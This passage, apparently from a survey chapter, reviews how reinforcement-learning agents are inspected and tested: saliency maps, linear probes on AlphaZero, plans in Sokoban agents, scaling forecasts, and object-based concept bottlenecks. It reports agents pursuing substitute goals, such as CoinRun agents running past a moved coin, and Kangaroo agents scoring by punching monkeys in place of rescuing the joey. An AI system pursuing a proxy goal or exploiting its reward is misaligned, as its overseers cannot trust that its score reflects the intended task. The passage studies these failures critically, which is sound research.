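Saliency in Breakout agents is often high around a tunnel, a gap in the brick wall that lets the ball bounce around behind it. This fits the popular explanation that the agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks to the left, the saliency around the tunnel weakened, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore it. The agent may have responded to a tunnel in one particular place, which is possible because the later layers of a typical Atari network have position-specific weights.

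The next test used Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the number on the screen in four ways, for example by fixing it or replacing it with random values. The agent earned less reward in each case, so it was using the score. In a deterministic game, the score may tell an agent how far it has got along a memorised route. However, the score's saliency stayed much the same whether a change reduced the reward a little or a lot, so the map correctly identified the score as an input that mattered but gave almost no indication of how it affected the agent's play.

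The last explanation was that the Amidar agent attends more to enemies when they are near. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, every correlation was close to zero. The researchers had formed this hypothesis by watching the saliency maps, so the pattern they saw was probably an illusion.

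Atrey and colleagues showed that an explanation based on a saliency map can look convincing and still fail a simple experiment, and that researchers had seldom run such experiments. Their results do not show that most of the 46 published claims are false, because they tested only three hypotheses on two games and trained their own agents instead of testing the ones in the surveyed papers.

### How a linear probe works

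Saliency maps show where a network is sensitive, but not what it computes there. A linear probe looks for a particular concept in the network's activations. Researchers choose a concept c that they can calculate for any input, record the activations z of one layer on many inputs, and fit

g(z) = w·z + b

so that g(z) is as close to c as possible. The network itself does not change. They then measure the fit on new inputs:

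r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)²/Σ(c − c̄)²

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average c̄ has an r² of 0. If the ball in Pong is at heights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four screens, and the probe is wrong by 0.1 on each, then r² = 1 − 0.04/0.20 = 0.8.

Probes can find information in features that have no obvious meaning. In an earlier example, a network had the features f₁ = 2b + p and f₂ = b + 2p, where b and p are the heights of the ball and the paddle. A probe with the weights 2/3 and −1/3 recovers b exactly, because (2f₁ − f₂)/3 = b.

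A probe can decode information that plays no part in an agent's decisions. In the same network, the weights 1/3 and 1/3 also recover b + p, the sum of the two heights, exactly. But the network's output is f₁ − f₂ = b − p. If both features rise by 0.3, the decoded sum rises by 0.2 and the output does not change. To find out whether an agent uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

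A probe can also succeed by detecting something else that nearly always occurs with its target in the test data. A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, because the network may encode it in a way that no weighted sum can recover.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess suits this method because programmers have already written formulas for many human concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for the hand-made features of Stockfish 8, plus 116 concepts of their own, in a network that had learned only from self-play. They trained AlphaZero for a million steps and fitted separate probes to each of its 20 blocks of layers at many points during training. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games.

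In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues compared probes on the trained network with probes that read the board directly and probes on a network with random weights. Probes on the trained network did better for many concepts, so training had made these concepts easier to read. The table gives some of the results.

| Concept | Where probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks, from 64,000 training steps onward |
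| Whether the player is in check or can capture the queen | Improves over the early blocks |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Improves throughout the network |
| Threats and material imbalance, as Stockfish scores them | Best in an early block, then much worse in later ones |
| Some pawn concepts, such as how many pawns stand on the bishop's colour | Low or near zero everywhere |

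Many concepts became readable at about the same time, starting around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. The order in which concepts became important resembles the way people learn. Early in training, material was the best predictor of AlphaZero's value estimate, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

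The result for checkmate threats suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead before any tree search begins. The fall in accuracy for threats and material imbalance is harder to interpret. The network may use these quantities as intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may later encode them in a more complicated form. The network may not represent the pawn concepts, or the probes may have failed to find them because each probe was penalised for using many activations and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other piece.

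McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was least accurate. In all 12 of those where the probe overrated White's position, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because the engine's search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for it in its evaluation.

McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not whether AlphaZero uses a concept. Testing whether it does is difficult in chess because the concepts are entangled. For example, moving a piece so that the queen is no longer under attack may also change king safety and mobility. Their evidence therefore does not show how far AlphaZero's moves depend on the concepts the probes found.

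In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in the deeper layers, which are closest to the choice of move.

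### Concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A probe can only look for a concept that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that chess players might not have. Their method has four main steps:

1. AlphaZero's tree search supplies a line of play that it prefers and several lines that it considers worse.
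2. An optimisation finds a direction v in the network's activations such that v·z is higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones. It favours directions that involve few activations.
3. A teaching test keeps only useful directions. The researchers train another network on positions that exemplify the concept and check whether it gets better at similar positions.
4. A novelty test keeps only directions that carry more information about AlphaZero's games than about human games.

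The inequality in the second step is reversed for concepts that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers searched two late layers, where the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games.

In one example, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes several moves and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

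In a 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues report using examples to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four top grandmasters, among them former and current world champions. The players first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried new puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, and the share of answers that matched AlphaZero's choice rose by 6 to 42 percentage points.

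All four players improved, but the evidence is limited. With at most 48 puzzles, a gain of 6 percentage points is fewer than three puzzles. The players were compared only with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. They might also have learned a general lesson, such as considering quiet moves that look unnatural, instead of the particular concept. The study still makes a good case that people can learn something from a network's features without having a name for it.

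### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The strongest evidence about what a learned feature does comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Unlike AlphaZero, which plans with a hand-written tree search, the Sokoban agents are model-free: they were given no search procedure or model of the game. Yet they seem to have learned to plan.

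*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) used probes to find concepts related to planning in an agent called DRC. The paper traced plans forming in the agent's activations, then changed the activations to check that the plans affected what the agent did. The AlphaZero probes lacked this check. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the agent began to play better when given extra time to compute before moving, which is another sign of planning.

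*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) reports that a similar network contains a plan, which predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives the network more steps of computation before it pushes a box. The paper shows that training rewards this behaviour.

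A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of how the network builds its plans. Certain channels of its memory, which are grids laid out like the level, each stand for one direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. The filters between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position.

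For example, if a box is in column 3 and its goal is in column 6 of the same row, the plan needs high values in the "right" channel at columns 3, 4 and 5. The network extends the plan forward from the box and backward from the goal until the two ends meet. Obstacles produce negative values, which discourage routes that run into them. A convolutional network's shared filters suit this process because a push works the same way anywhere on the grid.

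Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial, and Sokoban is a favourable case. Its state fits on a grid and its rules are simple, so researchers know what a plan should look like before they search for one. Finding the plans of an agent that controls a walking robot would be much harder.

### Varied training and readable features

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels in which the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each group of hidden features in a CoinRun agent contributed to its value estimate. They identified features that responded to things like the coin and particular hazards, and used these features to explain some of the agent's failures. When they edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to certain hazards, it ran into those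 hazards more often.

From this work, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training environment is varied enough. An agent trained on only a few levels can do well by memorising accidental details of each one, but an agent trained on many levels does better with features that mean the same thing in every level, such as one that responds to any enemy. When they trained agents on different numbers of levels, those trained on more levels tended to have more interpretable features and to play new levels better.

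The hypothesis fits Atrey and colleagues' results, since Breakout always begins with the same wall of bricks and an agent has little need for a general concept of a tunnel. But the direct evidence comes from one game and depends on people's judgement of which features are interpretable. It is also unclear whether variety directly makes features interpretable, or whether both result from something else that changes with the number of levels.

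Work on language models is only indirect evidence about agents trained from pixels. McGrath and colleagues point out that earlier findings of human concepts in networks, such as grammatical structure in language models, came from systems trained on human-generated data. A language model learns from text in which people have already named the things that matter to them. It also produces words, which researchers can compare with its activations. A Pong agent receives only screens and points, and it can only move a paddle. Researchers can use methods such as linear probes on both kinds of system, but they have less reason to expect the agent's features to match words that people use.

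### What inspection can predict

Explaining an agent's behaviour afterwards is easier than predicting it, because people can often find a story that fits what the agent has already done. The Sokoban plans make prediction possible, since they show moves that the agent has not yet made. A person could in principle use them to stop the agent before an irreversible mistake. However, the agent forms a plan only after it has seen the level, so the plans do not show what it would do in a level it has not seen.

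Understanding how a network works can let researchers make a wider range of predictions, including what will happen if they change part of it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used what they had learned about a network's planning to extend it to much larger puzzles than those in its training, and the extended network could still solve them. Hilton and colleagues' edits to a network also had the effect implied by their interpretation of its features.

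Inspection has a weaker record at finding unknown flaws. The researchers had planted the hint pixels themselves, and the Ms. Pac-Man agents' low scores had already shown that something was wrong. The claim that the Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent was a prediction about new conditions, but the study did not test it. None of these studies used inspection alone to find a hidden flaw in an apparently successful agent and then confirmed the flaw by experiment.

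Inspection is difficult partly because researchers have to decide what to look for. McGrath and colleagues' long list of chess concepts contained only those that chess players and programmers already considered important. Schut and colleagues avoided such a list, but they filtered for concepts that improve play. Both methods could miss a feature that is useless in normal play and harmful in unusual situations.

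## Tests of behaviour in changed conditions

Two agents with the same score may behave quite differently in conditions that neither met in training. Researchers can now forecast fairly well how an agent will score after more training, but these forecasts do not show how it will behave when its surroundings change. Playing Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent against a new opponent would have shown how it responds to such a change.

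### Forecasts of the score

Raw scores are awkward to forecast because rewards often come in uneven amounts that do not track how much an agent has learned. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, therefore rated agents against one another. They ran every trained agent on the same set of levels, counted the agent with the higher return on each level as the winner, and turned the win rates into Elo ratings. They used the actor-critic method A2C in two games with generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax, and fitted

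Elo = a + d·log₁₀C

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For Starpilot, d is 241, so a tenfold increase in computation adds 241 rating points, enough for the stronger agent to win about 80 per cent of levels. Zheng and colleagues fitted the law on runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations it predicted a rating of 1,392, but the agents reached 1,312. An agent 80 points above its opponent should win 61 per cent of contests instead of 50, so the forecast was off by about 11 percentage points of win rate. A similar law for the average return extrapolated much worse, and in Craftax it did not fit even the runs it was based on.

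Agents that learn values by TD can reuse stored experience, so researchers can also ask how much data an agent needs to reach a given score. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, related this amount, D, to the number of updates per step of experience, σ:

D = D_min + (β/σ)^α

Rybkin and colleagues fitted D = D_min × (1 + (σ/4.02)^−0.69) to results from four simulated walking and running bodies, where D is the amount of data the agent needs and σ is the number of updates per step. The agent needs about 3.6 times D_min with one update per step and about 1.6 times D_min with eight. Using eight updates instead of one therefore saves more than half of the data but requires about 3.6 times as many updates in total. Rybkin and colleagues left the most extreme settings out of the fit and plotted them against the fitted curves, but gave no numerical error.

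Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added a term for the number of parameters N:

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

Fu and colleagues also found a reason why small networks scale badly. Larger batches of experience reduced the TD error on the training data, but in small networks they often increased it on held-out data. A small network has to use the same features for many situations, so fitting the value of one situation can disturb the values of others, including values used as training targets. To check this, they trained an extra network only to copy the targets. It did worse on held-out data when the targets came from a small network, even if the extra network was large.

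Reinforcement learning on language models needs a different curve, because a pass rate cannot rise above 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. If R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is 0.4 at C_mid and 0.56 after 90,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and the results stayed close to it when they continued the run to 100,000. But a curve holds for only one training recipe. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

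*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one, R = R₀ + B·log(C/C_ref), which describes the range before the ceiling becomes apparent. Both curves fitted the observed range very well.

| Task | What the law predicts | Reach of the forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | Rating, from computation | 10 and 100 times the fitted range | 5.8 and 11.3 points of win rate |
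| Craftax | Rating, from computation | 10 and 100 times the fitted range | 6.4 and 11.4 points of win rate |
| Simulated robots | Data needed, from updates and network size | Settings beyond those fitted | 18.0% (10.0% on fitted settings) |
| Language models, mathematics | Pass rate, from computation | Twice the fitted range | Small in both studies |
| Language models, coding and planning | Pass rate, from computation | Twice the fitted range | More variable |

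These forecasts are useful for deciding whether to pay for a larger run, but they all assume that the agent will face the same kind of levels or problems as before, and they reveal little about how it will earn its score. In Craftax, for example, a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Agents in the middle of this range had learned to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward, and had largely stopped fighting enemies, although fighting still earned reward. A rising score would not have revealed this loss of a skill. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, which favours the smaller network because it trains on more data for the same computation.

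### New levels of the same game

The mildest change is a new level that follows the same rules. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to test this, in which an agent can train on one set of generated levels and then play another. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the only reward is for collecting the coin at the far right.

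Procgen extends the idea to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) recommend training on 500 levels of each game because agents begin to generalize near that number. Agents trained this way still did much worse on new levels in most of the games. In some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on the training levels too. Researchers also use an easier version, described in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), with 200 training levels and 25 million steps instead of the standard 200 million.

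A few hundred levels would be plenty for a person, who already knows what platforms and pits are, but an agent that starts from random weights can memorise a separate route through each of 500 levels.

### Background details that track progress

An agent can also fail on a new level with the same rules because it has linked reward to details of the observation that have no effect on what happens. Song and colleagues (2019) call this observational overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, and study it by presenting one underlying task through many different observations. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes each observation as a combination of useful features and purely decorative ones that change from one version to the next.

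A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct action is a number equal to x, the position of an object that matters. The observation also contains y, the position of a cloud in the background, and in every training level y happens to equal x. The policy is

a = w₁x + w₂y

Any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct output in training. Because the inputs are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so if both start at 0, both end at 0.5. In a new level with x = 1 and y = −1, the agent then outputs 0 instead of 1. Starting from other weights doesn't solve the problem. If w₁ starts at 0.3 and w₂ at −0.1, the difference between them stays at 0.4, so they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the output in the new level is 0.4.

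Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step control problem, a linear policy trained by gradient descent from random starting weights must have a gap between its performance in training and in new conditions. They also studied the effect in neural networks, but the linear case is more informative here because a linear policy has no hidden layers in which to learn features.

### The moved coin

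In these failures, the agent plays worse. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can instead keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. The researchers then made test levels that differed only in that the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

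The reward was correct, but it could not have prevented this behaviour. In every training level, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end take the character to the same place and earn the same 10 points, so no update based on those returns can favour one policy over the other. Adding more levels of the same kind does not help. The 100,000 levels varied the obstacles, which taught the agents to handle them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

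What the agent learned therefore depended on the inductive biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler to detect than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. That is plausible for "move right", but their experiments do not measure how simple each goal is for the network.

The test score alone would have been misleading, because a character that runs to the right often bumps into the coin. In a replication titled *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while an agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava better rather than from pursuing the coin.

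Slightly varying the coin's position during training changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in new levels. There is no general rule for how much variety is enough, however. In a maze game where the goal is a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in the upper right corner and then enlarged the region where it could appear. Agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

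### Which goal did the agent learn?

The CoinRun agents' behaviour could be described as moving right or as heading for the wall at the end. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the character could pass through. The agents ran through it in all 114 cases where they reached it.

The critic, the part of the agent that estimates values, gave its highest values just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The actor therefore pursued neither the coin nor the place the critic valued most. Even a perfect critic might not guarantee that the actor learns the intended goal.

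Two further experiments used different kinds of ambiguity:

- In a maze, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the test offered a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so it is hard to call either choice wrong until someone says which was intended.
- In another maze, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

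The second case shows that a substitute goal need not match the reward perfectly during training. Keys were scarce and came before every reward, so collecting them was a good strategy as long as chests were plentiful.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally, to separate a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. The definition compares two explanations of an agent's path through the environment: that the agent is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule that responds to whatever is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.067 for one that wandered at random after a change of starting point.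 The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually judge by watching the agent's behaviour.

### Atari games made easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified Atari games, since a harder game should lower an agent's score anyway. Without further training, the agents did far worse on the simpler versions than on the originals, whereas people did not. This happened with several algorithms and network architectures, and Blüml and colleagues attribute it to shortcuts the agents had learned.

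In Pong, one such shortcut is to use the position of the opponent's paddle. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent that compares its own paddle with the opponent's can play well without tracking the ball closely. If the opponent stands still, the game becomes easier for an agent that watches the ball, but an agent that relies on the shortcut moves its paddle to the wrong place.

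This case resembles the cloud example, except that the opponent's paddle is part of the game and affects what happens. An encoder that kept only information relevant to reward would therefore keep information about the paddle. The agent's mistake is in how it uses that information, and training against the usual opponent does little to correct this.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

KataGo's average strength is a poor guide to how it plays in its weakest positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat it, with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. These adversaries won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97 per cent when it searched enough to be superhuman, although they lost even to amateurs.

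The same adversaries also beat other superhuman Go programs that they had never trained against. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it consistently. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack were still vulnerable.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood freshly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably belonged to the same general class as the old ones, so the defended programs had learned to resist particular attacks but not the class as a whole.

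Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the game is narrow and its programs train against an opponent that is trying to win. But in self-play that opponent is a version of the same program, with much the same weaknesses. A strategy that no version plays does not appear in the training data, however many games are played.

### Are learned features to blame?

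None of these studies tested whether the agents failed because their features were learned rather than hand-engineered. To test that, researchers would have to train two agents with the same rewards, levels and algorithm, give only one of them hand-engineered features, and then change the conditions.

The nearest comparison is between deep agents and neurosymbolic agents, which combine learning with explicit symbols or rules. According to *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, neurosymbolic agents adapt to modified games more easily because they learn separate skills that people can combine or adjust. The framework can also give agents a list of on-screen objects instead of pixels. The reported ease of adaptation is some evidence that symbolic inputs help, but neurosymbolic agents also choose actions differently, so any advantage could come from their rules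 as much as from their inputs.

CoinRun shows why hand-made features would not be enough on their own. If a designer gives the agent both its distance from the coin and its distance from the end of the level, the two numbers are nearly identical in the usual training levels, so reward cannot determine which one the agent should use. The agent that watched the cloud had the same problem. If the designer supplies only the distance from the coin, the agent cannot aim for the wall and the problem disappears. But if the designer concludes from the usual levels that the agent needs only its distance from the end, the result is worse than what Langosco and colleagues observed. A pixel agent can learn to go for the coin once a few training levels have it elsewhere, but no change to the training levels can teach this to an agent that never receives the coin's position.

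The successful hand-made feature relies on the designer's knowledge that the goal of the game is to reach the coin. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels gives the agent much the same information. Both methods require someone to notice in advance that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places.

There is also direct evidence that an agent's features do not determine which goal it pursues. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic shared one convolutional encoder, but the actor moved the agent through the wall while the critic assigned the highest value to the space in front of it. This difference must have arisen in how the later layers used the shared features. The encoder may also have represented the coin. Hilton and colleagues found features that responded to the coin in their own CoinRun agent, so an agent could have a coin feature and still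 not act on it when the coin is moved.

Adversaries beat KataGo despite its hand-made Go features, which shows that adding expert knowledge to a deep network does not necessarily close such gaps. Learned features could still be responsible, because KataGo's network learned many more from those inputs. The human players in the Atari study make it harder to blame learned features in general. They coped with the simplified versions, and people also learn much of what they see in a game, though from far more varied experience than one Atari cartridge provides.

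Systems with hand-written formulas also fail when their designers' assumptions do not hold. Blob-PROST may have merged separate objects in Asterix, and Stockfish's formula, without its search, can miss the capture of a queen. But someone can read either formula and work out where it will go wrong before running a test. With the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues had to suspect that the coin's position mattered, build levels with the coin in a different place, and test the agents on them.

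## Experiments in controlling agents with learned features

A designer can rule out some mistakes in a linear agent by deleting a feature. Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle up when this score is positive and down when it is negative:

score = 0.5b + 0.5e − p

Here b is the height of the ball, e the height of the opponent's paddle and p the height of the agent's paddle. Because the opponent follows the ball, b and e are usually almost equal, and the score, 0.5b + 0.5e − p, is close to b − p. If the opponent stops at 0.2 while the ball is at 0.8 and the agent's paddle is at 0.6, the score is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the agent moves down, away from the ball. If the designer removes e and retrains the agent, moving the opponent's paddle can no longer change the score, whatever the agent learns.

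A network trained on pixels may have no separate feature to delete. It might have learned f₁ = b + e and f₂ = b − e, and use the score 0.5f₁ − p. Deleting f₂ would not change the score, which doesn't include it. Deleting f₁ would remove most of the network's information about the ball as well as about e, because f₂ is nearly always close to zero. If the encoder kept training, it could relearn b + e from the pixels.

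The designer could instead paint over the opponent's paddle in every frame, but the network could still estimate the paddle's height from the ball's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let a random agent play Pong and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, so the ball's height accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the paddle's. This is harmless in Pong, where the agent should be watching the ball anyway, but it would matter in a task where people wanted to keep the information from the agent. Hand-made features can leak information in the same way, but checking a list of ten features is much easier than checking the 28,224 numbers that DQN receives.

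People can also control an agent by changing what it receives, editing the activations inside its network, replacing the network with a simpler policy, or blocking some of its actions.

### Object lists instead of pixels

In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) built software that turns each Atari screen into a list of objects, with the category, position, size and colour of each. One of its two methods for finding objects looks for known colours in known parts of the screen. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same colour, so the rule for the paddle also has to specify where on the screen to look.

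The other method reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times faster. To find out what each byte meant, the researchers tracked objects with the colour-based method while people and programs played, and looked for bytes that changed with the objects' positions. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched the screen. The researchers had written these rules for more than 40 games. The rules are specific to each game, whereas Blob-PROST used the same list of features for every Atari game.

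They then trained agents on the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. After 20 million frames, these agents did at least as well as pixel agents in all eight games tested, with three training runs per game. Twenty million frames is only a tenth of DQN's training in 2015, and the pixel agents had to use some of those frames to learn to process images. The result supports using object positions for short training runs, but the pixel agents might have caught up with more training.

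Object lists can also leave out important information. In Ms. Pac-Man, the console's memory does not contain the maze walls, so the agent receives the positions of the ghosts but not of the walls. The walls don't move, so an agent could learn to allow for them, but only by trial and error.

Outside an emulator there is usually no memory to read, and the objects have to come from images. On seven Atari games, the better of two learned object detectors had an average F1 score of 77 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the memory reader. (The F1 score falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there.)

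### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces an agent to describe its observation in terms that people understand, and to choose its action from that description alone. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues built this way, called SCoBots, work in three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects and their properties. In the experiments, OCAtari supplied this list.
2. Functions that people wrote calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
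3. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers. The researchers then copy its behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

People can also guide the agent by removing concepts that seem irrelevant or by adding reward terms based on the concepts. The table shows average scores over three training runs of 20 million frames.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixel agent | Human |
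|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

In Boxing, the guided version of SCoBots scored 21 points less than the pixel agent and 28 less than the unguided version, although Delfosse and colleagues write that SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents in every game. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions from the guided version's inputs, so it could not tell which way the boxers were moving. This may explain the lower score, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

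The pixel agents were also weak baselines. They trained without reward clipping, a technique that Hessel and colleagues found clearly helpful on Atari. The same algorithm scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 20.9 in Pong when it was trained with clipping on an older version of the games.

The best argument for SCoBots is that people could correct the agents' faults. In Pong, the decision tree showed that the agent was comparing its own paddle with the opponent's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new agent could play against the invisible opponent, and its score in ordinary Pong did not fall. Importance maps, which resemble saliency maps, would not have revealed the problem, because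 they marked the ball and both paddles as important.

Removing a relation is a weaker correction than removing an object. When the researchers deleted all the relations, the decision trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the small networks did significantly worse in only one. A network can calculate the distance between two objects from their positions, so deleting only the distance between the paddles would not have stopped a network from comparing them.

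Fixing other faults required changing the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents can score more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. When rewarded for getting closer to the joey, the guided agent completed the level. In Skiing, rewards for speed and for approaching the flags produced most of the improvement in the table. The concepts made these rewards easy to write, but someone still had to know each game's goal.

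SCoBots can tolerate some errors in the object list. When the researchers hid 5 per cent of the objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels, the versions with small networks learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

### Learned variables without labels

An agent that could learn a separate feature for each object would give people something to delete without the work of writing detection rules. The method of Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues, which compares actions such as "up" and "stay", aims at this. In Pong, it would estimate the ratio

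P(p′, b′, e′ | up) / P(p′, b′, e′ | stay) = P(p′ | up) / P(p′ | stay)

where p′, b′ and e′ are the heights of the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle at the next step. The ball and the opponent move in the same way whichever action the agent chooses, at least until the next hit, so their probabilities cancel and only the agent's own paddle remains.

The same cancellation makes the method unsuitable for correcting the fault in Pong. The method separates things the agent controls directly, but the designer needs to separate the opponent's paddle from the ball, and the agent controls neither directly. The learned features also have no names. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues could match them to the true variables because their three test tasks, a taxi game and two grid worlds with rooms and doors, provided the values of those variables. In a new task, a person would have to work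 out what each feature meant before deciding whether to delete it.

### Steering a maze agent

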